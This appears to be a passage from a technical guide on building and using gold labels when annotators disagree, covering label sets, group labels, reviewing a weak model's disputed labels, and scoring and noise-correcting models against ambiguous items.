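A majority label needs no further annotation. It works well when the dissent is probably due to slips, as with the 93/7 vote on the headphones pair, or when the application needs one decision per item. But if many annotators make the same mistake, such as judging the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, the vote can turn that mistake into the gold label.

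A majority label also hides which people disagreed. Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group in DICES and compared them with rules fitted to the overall majority. For most groups, they found group-specific rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A model trained only on majority labels would not learn that these groups had objected. Keeping the vote counts and annotator identifiers with the majority label takes almost no extra effort and keeps the other options available.

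Recording the distribution of labels shows how large the minority was. This suits descriptive aims and training on soft labels, provided the team can collect enough labels. But the distribution doesn't show why annotators chose a label, and Jayaweera and Dorr note that annotators sometimes choose the same label for different reasons. It also doesn't show whether annotators who chose one label would have accepted another.

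### Record every acceptable label

Annotators can show that they would accept several labels if the task lets them select every label that reasonably applies, as VARIERR did. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show what is lost when annotators have to pick just one. Their model describes the process in three steps:

1. Each annotator has a set of labels they would consistently accept after careful thought. For a yes-or-no question, the set is "only yes", "only no" or "both". The shares of annotators holding each set form a vector, θ*.
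2. Some annotators make mistakes, such as overlooking a label they would have accepted. An error matrix, E, gives the probability that a person with one set reports another.
3. An annotator who must give one answer picks it from their reported set. A selection matrix, F, gives the probability of each pick.

The observed shares of forced choices, O, are then

O = F E θ*

Suppose that nobody makes mistakes, so E changes nothing, and that people who would accept both answers pick "yes" half the time. If 10% accept only "yes", 50% only "no" and 40% both, the observed shares are

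yes: 1 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.30

no: 0 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70

Very different opinions can produce the same 30/70 vote. All four groups below do:

| Group | Only yes | Only no | Both | How people answer | Would accept yes | Would accept no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 0% | No mistakes | 30% | 70% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 40% | Those who accept both pick yes half the time | 50% | 90% |
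| C | 20% | 40% | 40% | Those who accept both pick yes a quarter of the time | 60% | 80% |
| D | 25% | 75% | 0% | 10% give the opposite answer by mistake | 25% | 75% |

If the question is whether a comment is toxic, a moderator who removes comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic would keep the comment in groups A and D and remove it in B and C. More forced-choice votes wouldn't tell these cases apart. Even if the team knew that nobody made mistakes and knew exactly how people choose between two acceptable answers, it couldn't calculate two unknown shares from one observed share.

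Guerdan and colleagues prove that, without annotator error, forced choices reveal the true distribution only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that each possible set of reasonable answers has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. An option labelled "unsure" wouldn't work, because annotators would also choose it when they didn't know the answer.

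The model assumes that, for a given item, all annotators with the same set have the same chances of making a mistake and of picking each label. This is doubtful, given how much VARIERR's four annotators differed. The argument about lost information holds without this assumption, because letting annotators differ only adds unknowns. But corrections based on one average matrix could be wrong for particular items or annotators.

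The loss matters in practice when a team uses the labels to choose a model. Guerdan and colleagues tested this with language models as *judges*, which rate text in place of human annotators, much as a weak labeller does. They sampled each judge ten times per item in both formats, one asking for a single answer and the other for every reasonable answer. Annotators in the existing datasets had given only single answers, so the researchers simulated which labels those annotators would have accepted. They varied β, the chance that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the table above, β is 0 for group A, 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 for B and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for C.

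One task was to judge whether online comments were toxic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under standard validation, which checks how often a judge matches the majority of forced choices. When β was 0, Sonnet's filtering decisions also best matched those based on people's acceptable labels. Once β reached 0.3, Mistral Small's decisions matched best, although standard validation had ranked it seventh of eight. In an early draft, Sonnet's consistency at β = 0.3 was 34.5% below Mistral Small's, and a later version gives a 30% gap for the toxicity task. In the published abstract, Guerdan and colleagues report a maximum shortfall of 31% across 11 tasks and nine models.

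Whether this would happen with real annotators depends on their β, which the study didn't measure. The researchers consider 0.3 plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44. However, three other judges had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and a language model's answers to the two kinds of question are weak evidence of how people would answer them. The study shows that standard validation can choose the wrong judge by a wide margin, but not how often it does.

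A team with existing forced-choice data doesn't have to relabel everything. About 100 ratings collected in both formats were enough to estimate the selection matrix and choose judges almost as well as knowing the full matrix did. The individual entries in such an estimate are rough. If 70 of the 100 people answered "no" and 30% of those would also have accepted "yes", the 95% margin of error on the 30% is about ±11 points. The judges' values of β also varied widely from task to task, so each new task needs its own sample. If β is well below 0.2, the distribution of forced choices is probably good enough, because in these experiments choosing judges by the best measure based on it worked nearly as well.

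Selecting every reasonable label takes annotators more effort, so each answer will probably cost more. The team also has to decide how much support a label needs to be included in the acceptable set. With a threshold of 50%, the set is {no} for groups A and D and {yes, no} for B and C. A threshold below the slip rate, which was about 8% on ChaosNLI's check items, would include plain mistakes.

Under a prescriptive aim, votes should only suggest candidates for an item's label set. Guerdan and colleagues define the set as every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation of the task, so a label that depends on a popular misreading doesn't belong in it. For each candidate label, a reviewer should write down the reading that supports it and check that the labelling rule allows that reading. Reviewers need to be strict, because if an item's set contains all three NLI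 labels, no weak label on it can count as wrong.

A set of acceptable labels leaves the final choice to whoever uses the data. A moderator can remove every comment that might reasonably count as toxic, while a researcher estimating how common toxicity is can report a range. But the set doesn't distinguish a label that 90% of people accept from one that barely passes the threshold, so the file should also keep the share of people who accept each label.

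### Keep separate labels for groups

Separate gold labels make sense when people's backgrounds plausibly affect the answer and the eventual users need to know how. In one DICES conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot responds warmly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Oesterling and colleagues found that millennial annotators considered this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. A single label would hide that difference, and a distribution would show that annotators disagreed but not how their answers varied by age.

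Groups can disagree for reasons other than values. In another conversation, the chatbot seemed to recommend tea for a cough. College-educated annotators labelled this unsafe, and those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. The groups may disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be. Or one group may know more about when a cough is dangerous, in which case giving each group its own gold label would preserve a mistake.

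Like NUTMEG, this option requires enough annotators from each group and hides disagreement within groups. Oesterling and colleagues stress that their results don't show that demographic identity causes the differences, and they warn against using the results to predict an individual's judgment. A person can also belong to groups with opposite labels.

A team that needs one policy for everyone still has to combine the group labels. The researchers suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, so the policy covers whatever any group considers harmful. But their fitted rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe, never as safe, so each addition makes the policy stricter. If five groups each object to a different 4% of conversations, the combined policy flags another 20%. If a group accepts something the majority calls unsafe, its view has no effect.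 This may be reasonable for a product aimed at children, but it is a value judgment that the team should make openly.

### Mark the item as ambiguous, split it or remove it

Sometimes reviewers agree that an item is ambiguous but can't agree on which answers to accept, or don't have time to work them out. They can quickly flag the item as ambiguous instead. The item then has no gold answer, but people using the data can still account for the uncertainty.

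Nakamura and colleagues use flags to put limits on totals. Suppose that reviewers flag 26 of 100 texts as ambiguous and label 30 of the other 74 "yes". The share of "yes" texts is 30% if every flagged text counts as "no" and 56% if they all count as "yes". This range covers every way of resolving the ambiguous texts, provided the other labels are correct. Nakamura and colleagues advise flagging a text whenever a reviewer can't rule out a defensible alternative, because an unnecessary flag only widens the range, while a missed one can make it too narrow.

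Splitting an item keeps more information. Jayaweera and Dorr propose rewriting an ambiguous pair once for each reading and labelling each version. For the young man who "finished his case", one version could say that he is a lawyer in court and another that he is packing for a trip. "He finished pleading his case" follows from the first but not from the second. The rewriting takes skill. The new versions may also be easier than the texts the weak model has to label, so the original wording should stay in the gold set too, with both readings recorded.

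Removing an item from the gold set should be the last resort. It suits items with no recoverable meaning, such as a sentence fragment that could be about anything. Removing other ambiguous items makes the gold set less like the data the weak model will label, so estimates of the model's accuracy may be too high. Guerdan and colleagues argue that removing every ambiguous question is generally not an option in safety work, because many people regard the task itself as subjective.

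Removing items also doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest. Jayaweera and Dorr cite a re-annotation of RTE1, an early inference dataset, in which human judges agreed only 91% of the time even after the researchers filtered out problematic examples. A team that removes items should keep them in a separate file with the reason for each removal and report how many it removed, so that others can check whether the remaining set still represents the task.

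## Deciding whether a weak model's disputed label is an error

Once an item has an acceptable set, a weak label is wrong if it falls outside that set. It is hard to keep the weak label from influencing what goes into the set. Reviewers who know the model's answer can often think of a reading that supports it, and those who trust the gold label can often find a reason to reject any other label.

### A procedure for one mismatch

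1. Before anyone looks at the weak label, two reviewers independently write down every label the rule allows for the item and the reading that supports each, as described in the previous section. They settle their differences and save the result.
2. If the task has a checkable outcome, such as a chess engine's evaluation or a set of tests for a program, the team runs the check and puts its result ahead of the reviewers' opinions.
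3. Other reviewers see the item with one label at a time, in random order, without knowing where the label came from. They say whether the rule allows it. The team mixes in items on which the weak and gold labels match, so reviewers can't assume that somebody must be wrong.
4. If this turns up a reading that the first two reviewers missed, the team can add a label to the set, but it records the change and the reason. If most additions happen to rescue weak labels, the team should check whether the blinding failed.
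5. The team records a verdict from the table below.

| Weak label in the set? | Gold label in the set? | Verdict | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Weak error | Correct or drop the weak label |
| Yes | No | Gold error | Correct the gold label |
| Yes | Yes | Defensible alternative | Keep the weak label and record both answers as gold |
| No | No | Weak error and gold error | Correct both |

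If the reviewers can't agree on the set for an item, the team should mark the item "undecided" and report it separately instead of assigning it to a row.

Whether a disputed label is an error can depend on the labelling rule. In an example from *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, the thesis is that nuclear energy should be developed, and the sentence to label says that decommissioning a plant costs between $300 million and $5.6 billion. The gold label is "against". GPT-4 and Llama sometimes answered "no argument" because the sentence only states a cost, and the study treats this as a model error. That is correct if annotators are meant to label how a debater would use the sentence. If they are meant to label whether the sentence itself takes a side, "no argument" is correct and the gold label is wrong. If the rule doesn't specify which, both labels are defensible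 and the team needs to clarify the rule.

### Why the acceptable set comes first

It would be quicker to show reviewers the model's label and ask whether it is reasonable. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the gold labels in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to tag excerpts from recorded community conversations, such as discussions of vaccine decisions in New York. Annotators could apply any number of 20 tags to each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by a language model, either as text or already highlighted. Five people tagged each of 200 excerpts in each condition, and a tag counted as gold if at least three of them chose it.

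When annotators worked without seeing GPT-4's suggested tags, their gold tags included 40% of them. This rose to between 81% and 87% when they could see the suggestions, depending on how the tags were displayed. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the increase.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's tags against both kinds of gold label using F1, which penalises missed tags and false alarms. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Between the two sets of labels, a tag for people who based their vaccine decision on data went from 4 excerpts to 19, which would change what a researcher concluded about the community.

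Ordinary quality checks would not have caught this. Annotators got about 12% of the built-in comprehension questions wrong, with no significant difference between conditions. Those who saw suggestions were more confident in their work but no faster.

The experiment can't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. With 20 tags to consider, people probably overlook some valid ones, and a suggestion could remind them. Specialists might also resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do. Either way, the gold labels were no longer independent of the model they were supposed to test. For diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise recommends that developers who have to construct a reference standard do so independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any specimens.

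### Chess moves that only looked wrong

Chess is a useful test case because an engine can evaluate a disputed move regardless of who proposed it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one reference move. Their weak model, Qwen3-0.6B, could barely produce valid moves at first, so they trained it briefly on 10,000 labelled puzzles. Even after this training, it found the reference move on only 6.9% of puzzles.

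Their filter is a small neural network that takes as input the weak model's internal activations at the end of its answer. They trained it on labelled puzzles, counting only an exact match with the reference move as correct. They then applied it to other puzzles and kept the 50,000 weak labels with the highest scores. Of these, 95.27% matched the reference move and 4.73%, or about 2,365, did not.

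Stockfish rated many of the disputed moves above the reference move. Of all the disputed moves, 66.1% led to a winning mate. Some of these probably come from puzzles with several immediate checkmates. Lichess accepts any of them as a solution, but its data file lists only one.

Whether such a move is an error depends on the labelling rule. If the task is to find a winning move, a mating move is a defensible alternative. If the task is to find the strongest move, a weak label that beats the reference shows that the gold label is wrong, while a slower mate than the reference is the weak model's error. Under the "winning move" rule, at most about 800 of the disputed moves could be errors, or 1.6% of the training set instead of 4.73%. An engine's evaluation also depends on how long it searches, so a team should decide in advance how small a difference counts as a tie.

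The 66.1% applies only to mismatches among the moves the filter rated most likely to be correct. The weak model missed the reference on more than nine puzzles in ten, and most of its other mismatches were probably bad moves.

The table shows the percentage of test puzzles on which each student found the reference move. As reported earlier, students did slightly worse when reference moves replaced the disputed ones. The table includes those scores alongside the scores for unfiltered puzzles.

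| Training data | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered puzzles, weak moves | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered puzzles, reference moves | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Filtered puzzles, weak moves | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered puzzles, reference moves | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |

The drops on the filtered puzzles were 0.6, 0.1, 1.8 and 0.5 points. These drops are surprising because the test counts only reference moves as correct, which should favour students trained on those moves. The weak model's moves may have been better, or easier for the students to learn.

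Chance could also explain most of the drops. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared other pairs of chess students puzzle by puzzle, they found that a gap of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance, while gaps of 0.9 and 1.0 points probably weren't. By that standard, only the 1.8-point drop is clear. Those comparisons don't account for how much the scores would vary if the researchers retrained the same students.

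The gains over unfiltered weak labels support the researchers' view that their choice of puzzles mattered more than the disputed labels. For the 14B student, filtering raised the score by 6.0 points, and 5.5 points of that gain remained with reference moves. But part of the improvement comes from cleaner labels, since most of the unfiltered weak moves were wrong. Comparing the two rows with reference moves isolates the effect of puzzle choice, and the results are mixed. Filtering raised the scores of the 1.7B and 14B students by 1.8 and 3.7 points but lowered those of the 4B and 8B students by 1.0 and 0.8. The 8B student scored higher than it did with unfiltered reference moves only when its training data kept the disputed weak moves.

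The filter also favoured easier puzzles, so the researchers tried unfiltered weak labels with the same mix of difficulty. This improved the two smaller students but made the two larger ones slightly worse, so an easier training set can't be the whole explanation.

### A manual review of disputed argument labels

Most language tasks have no equivalent of a chess engine, so people have to judge the mismatches. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* took this approach with 200 sentences about the minimum wage from UKP, a dataset in which seven crowdworkers had labelled each sentence as supporting the thesis, opposing it or containing no argument. GPT-4o disagreed with the gold label on 31 sentences and o3-mini on 35. Both models disagreed with it on 20 of the same sentences, which gives the 46 mismatches mentioned earlier.

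| Verdict | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, gold label right | 17 (55%) | 21 (60%) |
| Gold label wrong, model right | 13 (42%) | 10 (29%) |
| Both wrong | 1 (3%) | 4 (11%) |

Accepting every gold label would have meant blaming GPT-4o for 13 mistakes made by annotators. The mismatches also included 18 real errors by GPT-4o and 25 by o3-mini, counting the cases where both labels were wrong, and a team would have missed these by dismissing the mismatches as annotation noise.

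The review allowed only one correct label per sentence, so it couldn't count a second label as defensible. This probably affected the counts. GPT-4o did better than o3-mini partly because it answered "no argument" more often, and reviewers often judged that answer correct because the sentence, read outside its discussion, didn't make clear which side it supported. Some of those sentences may have had two defensible labels, in which case the gold label was incomplete but not wrong. The study also doesn't mention blinding the reviewers, so knowing which label came from the model could have swayed their verdicts.

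### Mistakes that a review of mismatches misses

If the gold label is wrong and the weak model gives the same label, there is no mismatch to review. The hospital-beds item described earlier is a likely case, because a weak model that answers "entailment" would match the nearly unanimous gold label.

Medical statisticians know this problem from studies that compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. Researchers sometimes retest only the patients on whom the two tests disagree, and correct the older test's results where the retest contradicts them. The FDA advises against this practice, known as discrepant resolution, and illustrates the problem with an example of 220 patients whose true condition is known.

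| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both tests right | 204 |
| Both tests wrong | 7 |
| New test right, older test wrong | 8 |
| New test wrong, older test right | 1 |

The tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%. Retesting the other nine shows that the new test was right on eight of them, and correcting those eight raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. The new test then seems to have made only one mistake, but it actually made eight, because it was also wrong on seven of the 211 patients nobody retested.

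Corrections of this kind can only raise agreement, whether or not they are right. The FDA points out that even settling each disagreement by coin flip would raise it. Suppose a weak model matches the gold label on 850 of 1,000 items. If a coin decides each of the 150 mismatches, about 75 will count as gold errors, and the weak model's apparent accuracy will rise from 85% to about 92.5%.

Using a third language model as a tie-breaker is better than flipping a coin, but it has a similar weakness. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a careful way to handle such a result. A third test resolved 86 disagreements between a new system and an established one, agreeing with the new system on 55. The researchers reported these counts but changed none of the original results, because the third test was fallible and they had applied it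 only to the disagreements. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between a third model and the weak model is even harder to interpret.

The solution is to put a random sample of matching items through the same review. Suppose reviewers check 200 of the 850 matches and find six with a wrong shared label. That suggests about 26 shared mistakes among all 850, with a 95% range of roughly 12 to 54. If they find none, there could still be as many as 13. The argument-label review had no such sample. It suggested that shared mistakes might be rare, since items on which everyone agrees are probably easier, but based no figures on this.

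Teams with few contested items need this sample too. In Khan and Misri's data, the two labelling models agreed on the answer for the items behind 89% of the classifier's mistakes. Teams can also use the sample to estimate total error rates, which the next section covers.

### Do shared errors show ambiguity?

The method in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, described earlier, needs fewer resources to separate errors caused by the model from those caused by the task. It assumes that errors people also make are a sign of ambiguity, and uses the formula *hm*/(*h* + *m*) to attribute part of the model's error rate to the task. It calculates this part separately for near misses and larger errors.

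The study offers some support for this reading of human errors. After finishing, the two annotators ranked the four tasks by how clear the categories felt, and they made more of the corresponding kind of error on the tasks they found less clear. But difficult questions with one right answer can also feel unclear, and the comparison covers only four tasks.

The more basic problem, as noted earlier, is that the formula ignores which items people and the model got wrong. Suppose that each is wrong on 20 of 100 items. The formula assigns 20 × 20 / 40 = 10 of the model's errors to the task in all of these cases:

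| What happened | Items both got wrong | Model errors due to ambiguity | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 20 items are ambiguous | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| People and the model err on different clear items | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The same 20 items are hard but have one answer | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| The gold label is wrong on 20 clear items | 20 | 0 | 10 |

In the first row, the formula attributes half of the errors to the model even though ambiguity caused them all. In the last row, people and the model are both right, and the method counts faulty gold labels as task ambiguity. The study acknowledges that it depends on reliable gold labels, but the argument-label review shows that their reliability can't be assumed.

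Small samples add to the uncertainty. The main results use 20 items per task, which gives 40 labels from two people. An error rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about ±12 points, and more if the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

A team can keep the new annotators and drop the formula. Suppose they differ from the gold label on 20% of 200 items and the model differs on 30%. If these mismatches were unrelated, a given annotator and the model would both differ from the gold label on about 12 items. If the actual number is 30, something about those items causes mismatches in both, and the team should put all 30 through the review procedure. It might find that 12 are ambiguous, 10 are hard and 8 have the wrong gold label. Those 30 items would then include 12 of the model's 60 mismatches that are due to ambiguity, while the formula would attribute 24 to the task. The model's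 other 30 mismatches still need review, since a label can be defensible even if the annotator chose the gold one.

Kohli's nine models shared mistakes mostly for reasons other than human disagreement, which is another reason not to treat shared errors as ambiguity. The decomposition may still help a team guess whether a better prompt is worth trying, but it can't show whether any particular label is wrong.

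### Faults behind a defensible label

A weak label can be one of the acceptable labels for an item even if a faulty process produced it. Three kinds of fault are worth checking for, and the first is visible only across many items.

If a model always chooses the same side on disputed items, the pattern may be wrong even when each label is defensible. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* found that Llama 3.3 70B leaned strongly to one side on the death penalty. With one prompt, the model mislabelled 53.8% of sentences in favour and 5.6% of those against. When it misread a sentence labelled "no argument", it nearly always took it as opposing the death penalty. A reviewer who saw only one or two of those sentences might have accepted the model's reading.

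To test whether a weak model leans towards one label, a team could take 60 items on which entailment and neutral are both acceptable, with 60% of people favouring entailment on half of them and 60% favouring neutral on the other half. A model that always follows the majority will answer "neutral" 30 times, and one that chooses each label as often as people do will average 30 as well. If the weak model answers "neutral" 50 times, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The model may be applying a strict reading consistently, which is fine if the team wants that reading. Otherwise, the weak labels will underrepresent entailment.

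Harmless rewording of a prompt can change the labels a model gives. Two of the study's prompts asked almost the same question, but one required an answer in words and the other a single letter. The strongest models made more errors with the letter version. Another prompt, which stated the thesis more elaborately, made models more likely to label neutral sentences as supporting it. Rewording can also change a study's conclusions. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* cites a replication of 37 annotation tasks in which a few paraphrased prompts were enough to make any result statistically significant.

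A team can check an item by running the original prompt several times, then running several rewordings that leave the rule unchanged. The original prompt needs repeated runs because some models change their answers at random even when the wording stays the same. If the label changes only with the wording, it is weak evidence of how the model interprets the item. On an ambiguous item, however, a model may be close to evenly divided between two acceptable answers, so a small change in wording can change its answer. The same instability is a more serious fault on clear items.

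A model can give a defensible label for a wrong reason. In another of the study's examples, the thesis is that cloning should be allowed, and the sentence says that DNA cloning has helped create more nutritious plants. GPT-4 answered "no argument". That label would be defensible if an argument had to take a side, since the sentence only reports a use of cloning. But GPT-4's explanation was that the sentence doesn't address the ethical, legal or social implications of cloning humans or animals, which the thesis never mentions. The same mistake could produce a clearly wrong label on another sentence about plants.

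A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so the team should test it. Here, the team could change the thesis to "cloning plants should be allowed", which removes the stated objection. If GPT-4 still answers "no argument", the explanation probably wasn't the real reason, and the label may rest on the defensible reading. If the answer changes to "for", the team should keep the original label as defensible but check the model's other labels on cloning for the same mistake.

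## Scoring models against contested gold labels

Suppose a team has reviewed a gold set of 1,000 items with three possible labels. Only one label is defensible for 800 of the items, and two are defensible for the other 200. The weak model errs on 80 of the clear items. On the 200 ambiguous items, it gives the majority label 110 times, the other defensible label 60 times and the indefensible label 30 times. The model's error rate depends on how the team treats the ambiguous items.

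| Scoring method | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Against majority labels | 80 + 60 + 30 of 1,000 | 17% |
| Against acceptable sets | 80 + 30 of 1,000 | 11% |
| Ambiguous items removed | 80 of 800 | 10% |
| Nothing assumed about ambiguous items | 80 to 280 of 1,000 | 8% to 28% |

The 8% to 28% range applies when a team has flagged the 200 items but hasn't worked out which labels are acceptable. Knowing the acceptable labels raises the minimum to 11%, because the 30 indefensible labels are wrong on any reading. The maximum stays at 28%, because the right answer on the other flagged items could still be the defensible label that the weak model didn't give.

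If the labels are meant to apply a rule, 11% is the best single figure, because the rule allows the 60 minority labels. The 17% figure measures how often the weak model differs from the most common answer.

### What each error rate does to a noise correction

The choice matters more when a team uses the gold set to correct for the weak model's mistakes in the rest of the data. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) use the gold set to estimate a matrix *C*, whose entry *C*ᵢⱼ is the probability that an item with true label *i* gets weak label *j*. The strong model predicts the true label, the matrix converts this into a prediction of the weak label, and training compares that with the actual weak label. A prediction that differs from the weak label then avoids a large penalty if *C* gives that mistake a high probability. The researchers tested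 this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, by flipping labels to a wrong class at strengths from zero to 100%. With 5% of the labels trusted, the correction cut average error from 53.3% to 6.6%.

A simpler correction shows how the error rate affects the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives this formula for estimating the true share of a label, θ, from the share *p* that a model reports:

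θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *q*₁ is the chance that the model gives the label when the label is correct, and *q*₀ is the chance that it does not give the label when the label is wrong. Suppose the weak model labels half of 100,000 new items "entailment", and its errors are split evenly between the two wrong labels. With a 17% error rate, *q*₁ is 0.83 and *q*₀ is 0.915, so θ = 0.415 / 0.745 = 55.7%.

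| Error rate used | Labels treated as wrong | Corrected share of entailment |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (majority labels) | 17,000 | 55.7% |
| 11% (acceptable sets) | 11,000 | 53.3% |
| 10% (ambiguous items removed) | 10,000 | 52.9% |
| 8% to 28% (nothing assumed) | 8,000 to 28,000 | 52.3% to 62.1% |

With majority labels, the correction counts 6,000 defensible labels as mistakes. Removing ambiguous items makes it count too few mistakes. The weak model gives an indefensible label on 15% of ambiguous items, so if a fifth of the new items are ambiguous too, a correction using the 10% rate misses about 1,000 indefensible labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) warns of a similar problem in content moderation, where a correction goes wrong if the labeller's errors concentrate on items harder than those in the validation set.

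A single error rate of 17% is also wrong for most individual items, because the weak model errs against majority labels on 10% of clear items and 45% of ambiguous ones. Correcting the groups separately is difficult because the formula divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when this divisor is small. At a 45% error rate, the divisor is about 0.33, which triples any sampling error in *p*.

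Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate of *C* also assumes that, for a given item, the weak label doesn't depend on the true one. This holds automatically when each item has one true label. Their method still worked when simulated noise violated the assumption, which they suggest may be because nearly all their items did have one true label. Fewer items meet that condition in a gold set that is one-fifth ambiguous, so the method is less protected against violations of the assumption.

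Corrections that don't use error rates have a similar problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes one called PPI++, which adjusts the average gold label by the difference between the weak model's average on the new data and its average on the gold set. PPI++ still needs a single value for each gold item.

### Matching the score to the gold label

| Gold label | Suitable score | Weak model in the example |
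|---|---|---|
| Majority label with vote counts | Accuracy by level of agreement | 90% on clear items, 55% on ambiguous ones |
| Acceptable set | Set accuracy: how often the label is in the set | 90% on clear items, 85% on ambiguous ones |
| Label distribution | Distance between distributions | Needs probabilities or repeated runs |
| Labels by annotator or group | Error rate for each annotator or group | Needs a prediction for each |
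| Ambiguity flag | Bounds | 8% to 28% error |

The 55% is only slightly below the 60% that one annotator would average if people split 60/40 on these items.

The 85% accuracy on ambiguous items overstates the weak model's performance, because a random guess lands in a two-label set two-thirds of the time but matches a single gold label only one-third of the time. The model covers 85% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on clear items ((0.90 − 0.33) / 0.67), but only 55% on ambiguous ones ((0.85 − 0.67) / 0.33). A team should therefore report set accuracy separately for each set size.

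Distance metrics compare the probability a model gives each label with the share of annotators who chose it. The table shows two predictions for an item that 60% of annotators labelled entailment, 40% neutral and none contradiction.

| | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment / neutral / contradiction | 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.45 / 0.50 / 0.05 |
| Matches the majority label? | Yes | No |
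| Total variation distance | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.297 | 0.035 |
| KL divergence (bits) | 1.70 | 0.12 |

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 1. The *Brier score* is the sum of the squared differences. Prediction B is closer on all three measures, although its top label is wrong. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that a model like A misrepresents reality by treating an ambiguous case as certain. But if the team only needs the majority label, A is better.

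KL divergence depends on which distribution it is measured from. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) measures it from the human distribution, which heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a label people chose. Measuring it from the model's distribution instead penalises probability placed on labels that people didn't choose. Guerdan and colleagues found that reversing the direction changed which model came first in their toxicity test, where standard validation could pick the wrong judge. They also prove that two scores can rank models in opposite orders unless one always improves when the other does. A team should therefore choose its score before it sees the results.

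*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) lists another option, the correlation between the entropy of the model's label distributions and the entropy of the human distributions. This measures whether the model's uncertainty is high on the same items as people's, but not whether it is split between the same labels.

Scoring a model on the same annotator votes it was trained on can reward it for learning the annotators' mistakes. Kohli checked for this by training on labels from 80 of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators and scoring against labels from the other 20, and the conclusions did not change.

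Kohli also measured the distance between the votes of nine language models and those of the 100 annotators. The average total variation distance was 0.192 on the third of items with the lowest human entropy and 0.345 on the third with the highest. Some of this increase would occur with people too, because nine votes are a small sample. The votes of nine random annotators would be about 0.06 from the true shares on an item split 95/5 and 0.13 on one split 60/40. The models' distances are much larger, which fits Kohli's explanation that models with similar errors tend to settle on one label instead of spreading their votes as people do.

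### A model that always picks the same side

Set accuracy counts every defensible label as right, so it can't show whether a model settles every ambiguous item the same way. Suppose entailment and neutral are both acceptable on 200 items, and people favour entailment 60/40 on half of them and neutral 60/40 on the other half. A model that always answers "neutral" and one that chooses each label as often as people do would both score 100%.

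| | Always neutral | Same shares as people |
|---|---|---|
| Set accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy against the majority | 50% | 52% |
| Total variation distance, one answer per item | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Total variation distance, many answers per item | 0.50 | close to 0 |
| "Neutral" labels | 200 | about 100 |

Accuracy against the majority label barely separates the two, and the distance doesn't separate them well either if each model answers only once. Running the models many times on each item would reveal the difference, but the label count described earlier takes less compute and works with weak labels the team already has.

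*UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, measures how leniently language models judge ambiguous cases. Human annotators marked 711 model responses as partly aligned with human rights, and language models acting as judges then had to call each one aligned or misaligned. The leniency score is the percentage called aligned minus the percentage called misaligned, so it runs from −100 to 100. Judges given the same prompt differed by more than 100 points, and their leanings were stable when the prompt's wording changed. Cohen's kappa, precision and recall, the usual measures of agreement and accuracy, don't show which way a judge leans.

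*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that when a model has to settle an indeterminate case, its value judgment can appear to follow from the written criteria. Reporting which way the model leans on such cases, alongside set accuracy, lets readers see that a choice was made.

### Bounds for items nobody can settle

The 8% to 28% range comes from the method that Nakamura and colleagues use for flagged texts, which counts all the ambiguous items first as "no" and then as "yes". Let *A*ᵢ be 1 if item *i* is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear, and let *Ŷ*ᵢ be its observed label, with 1 for "yes". For *N* items, the average lies between

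lower bound = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − *A*ᵢ) *Ŷ*ᵢ

upper bound = (1/*N*) Σ [(1 − *A*ᵢ) *Ŷ*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ]

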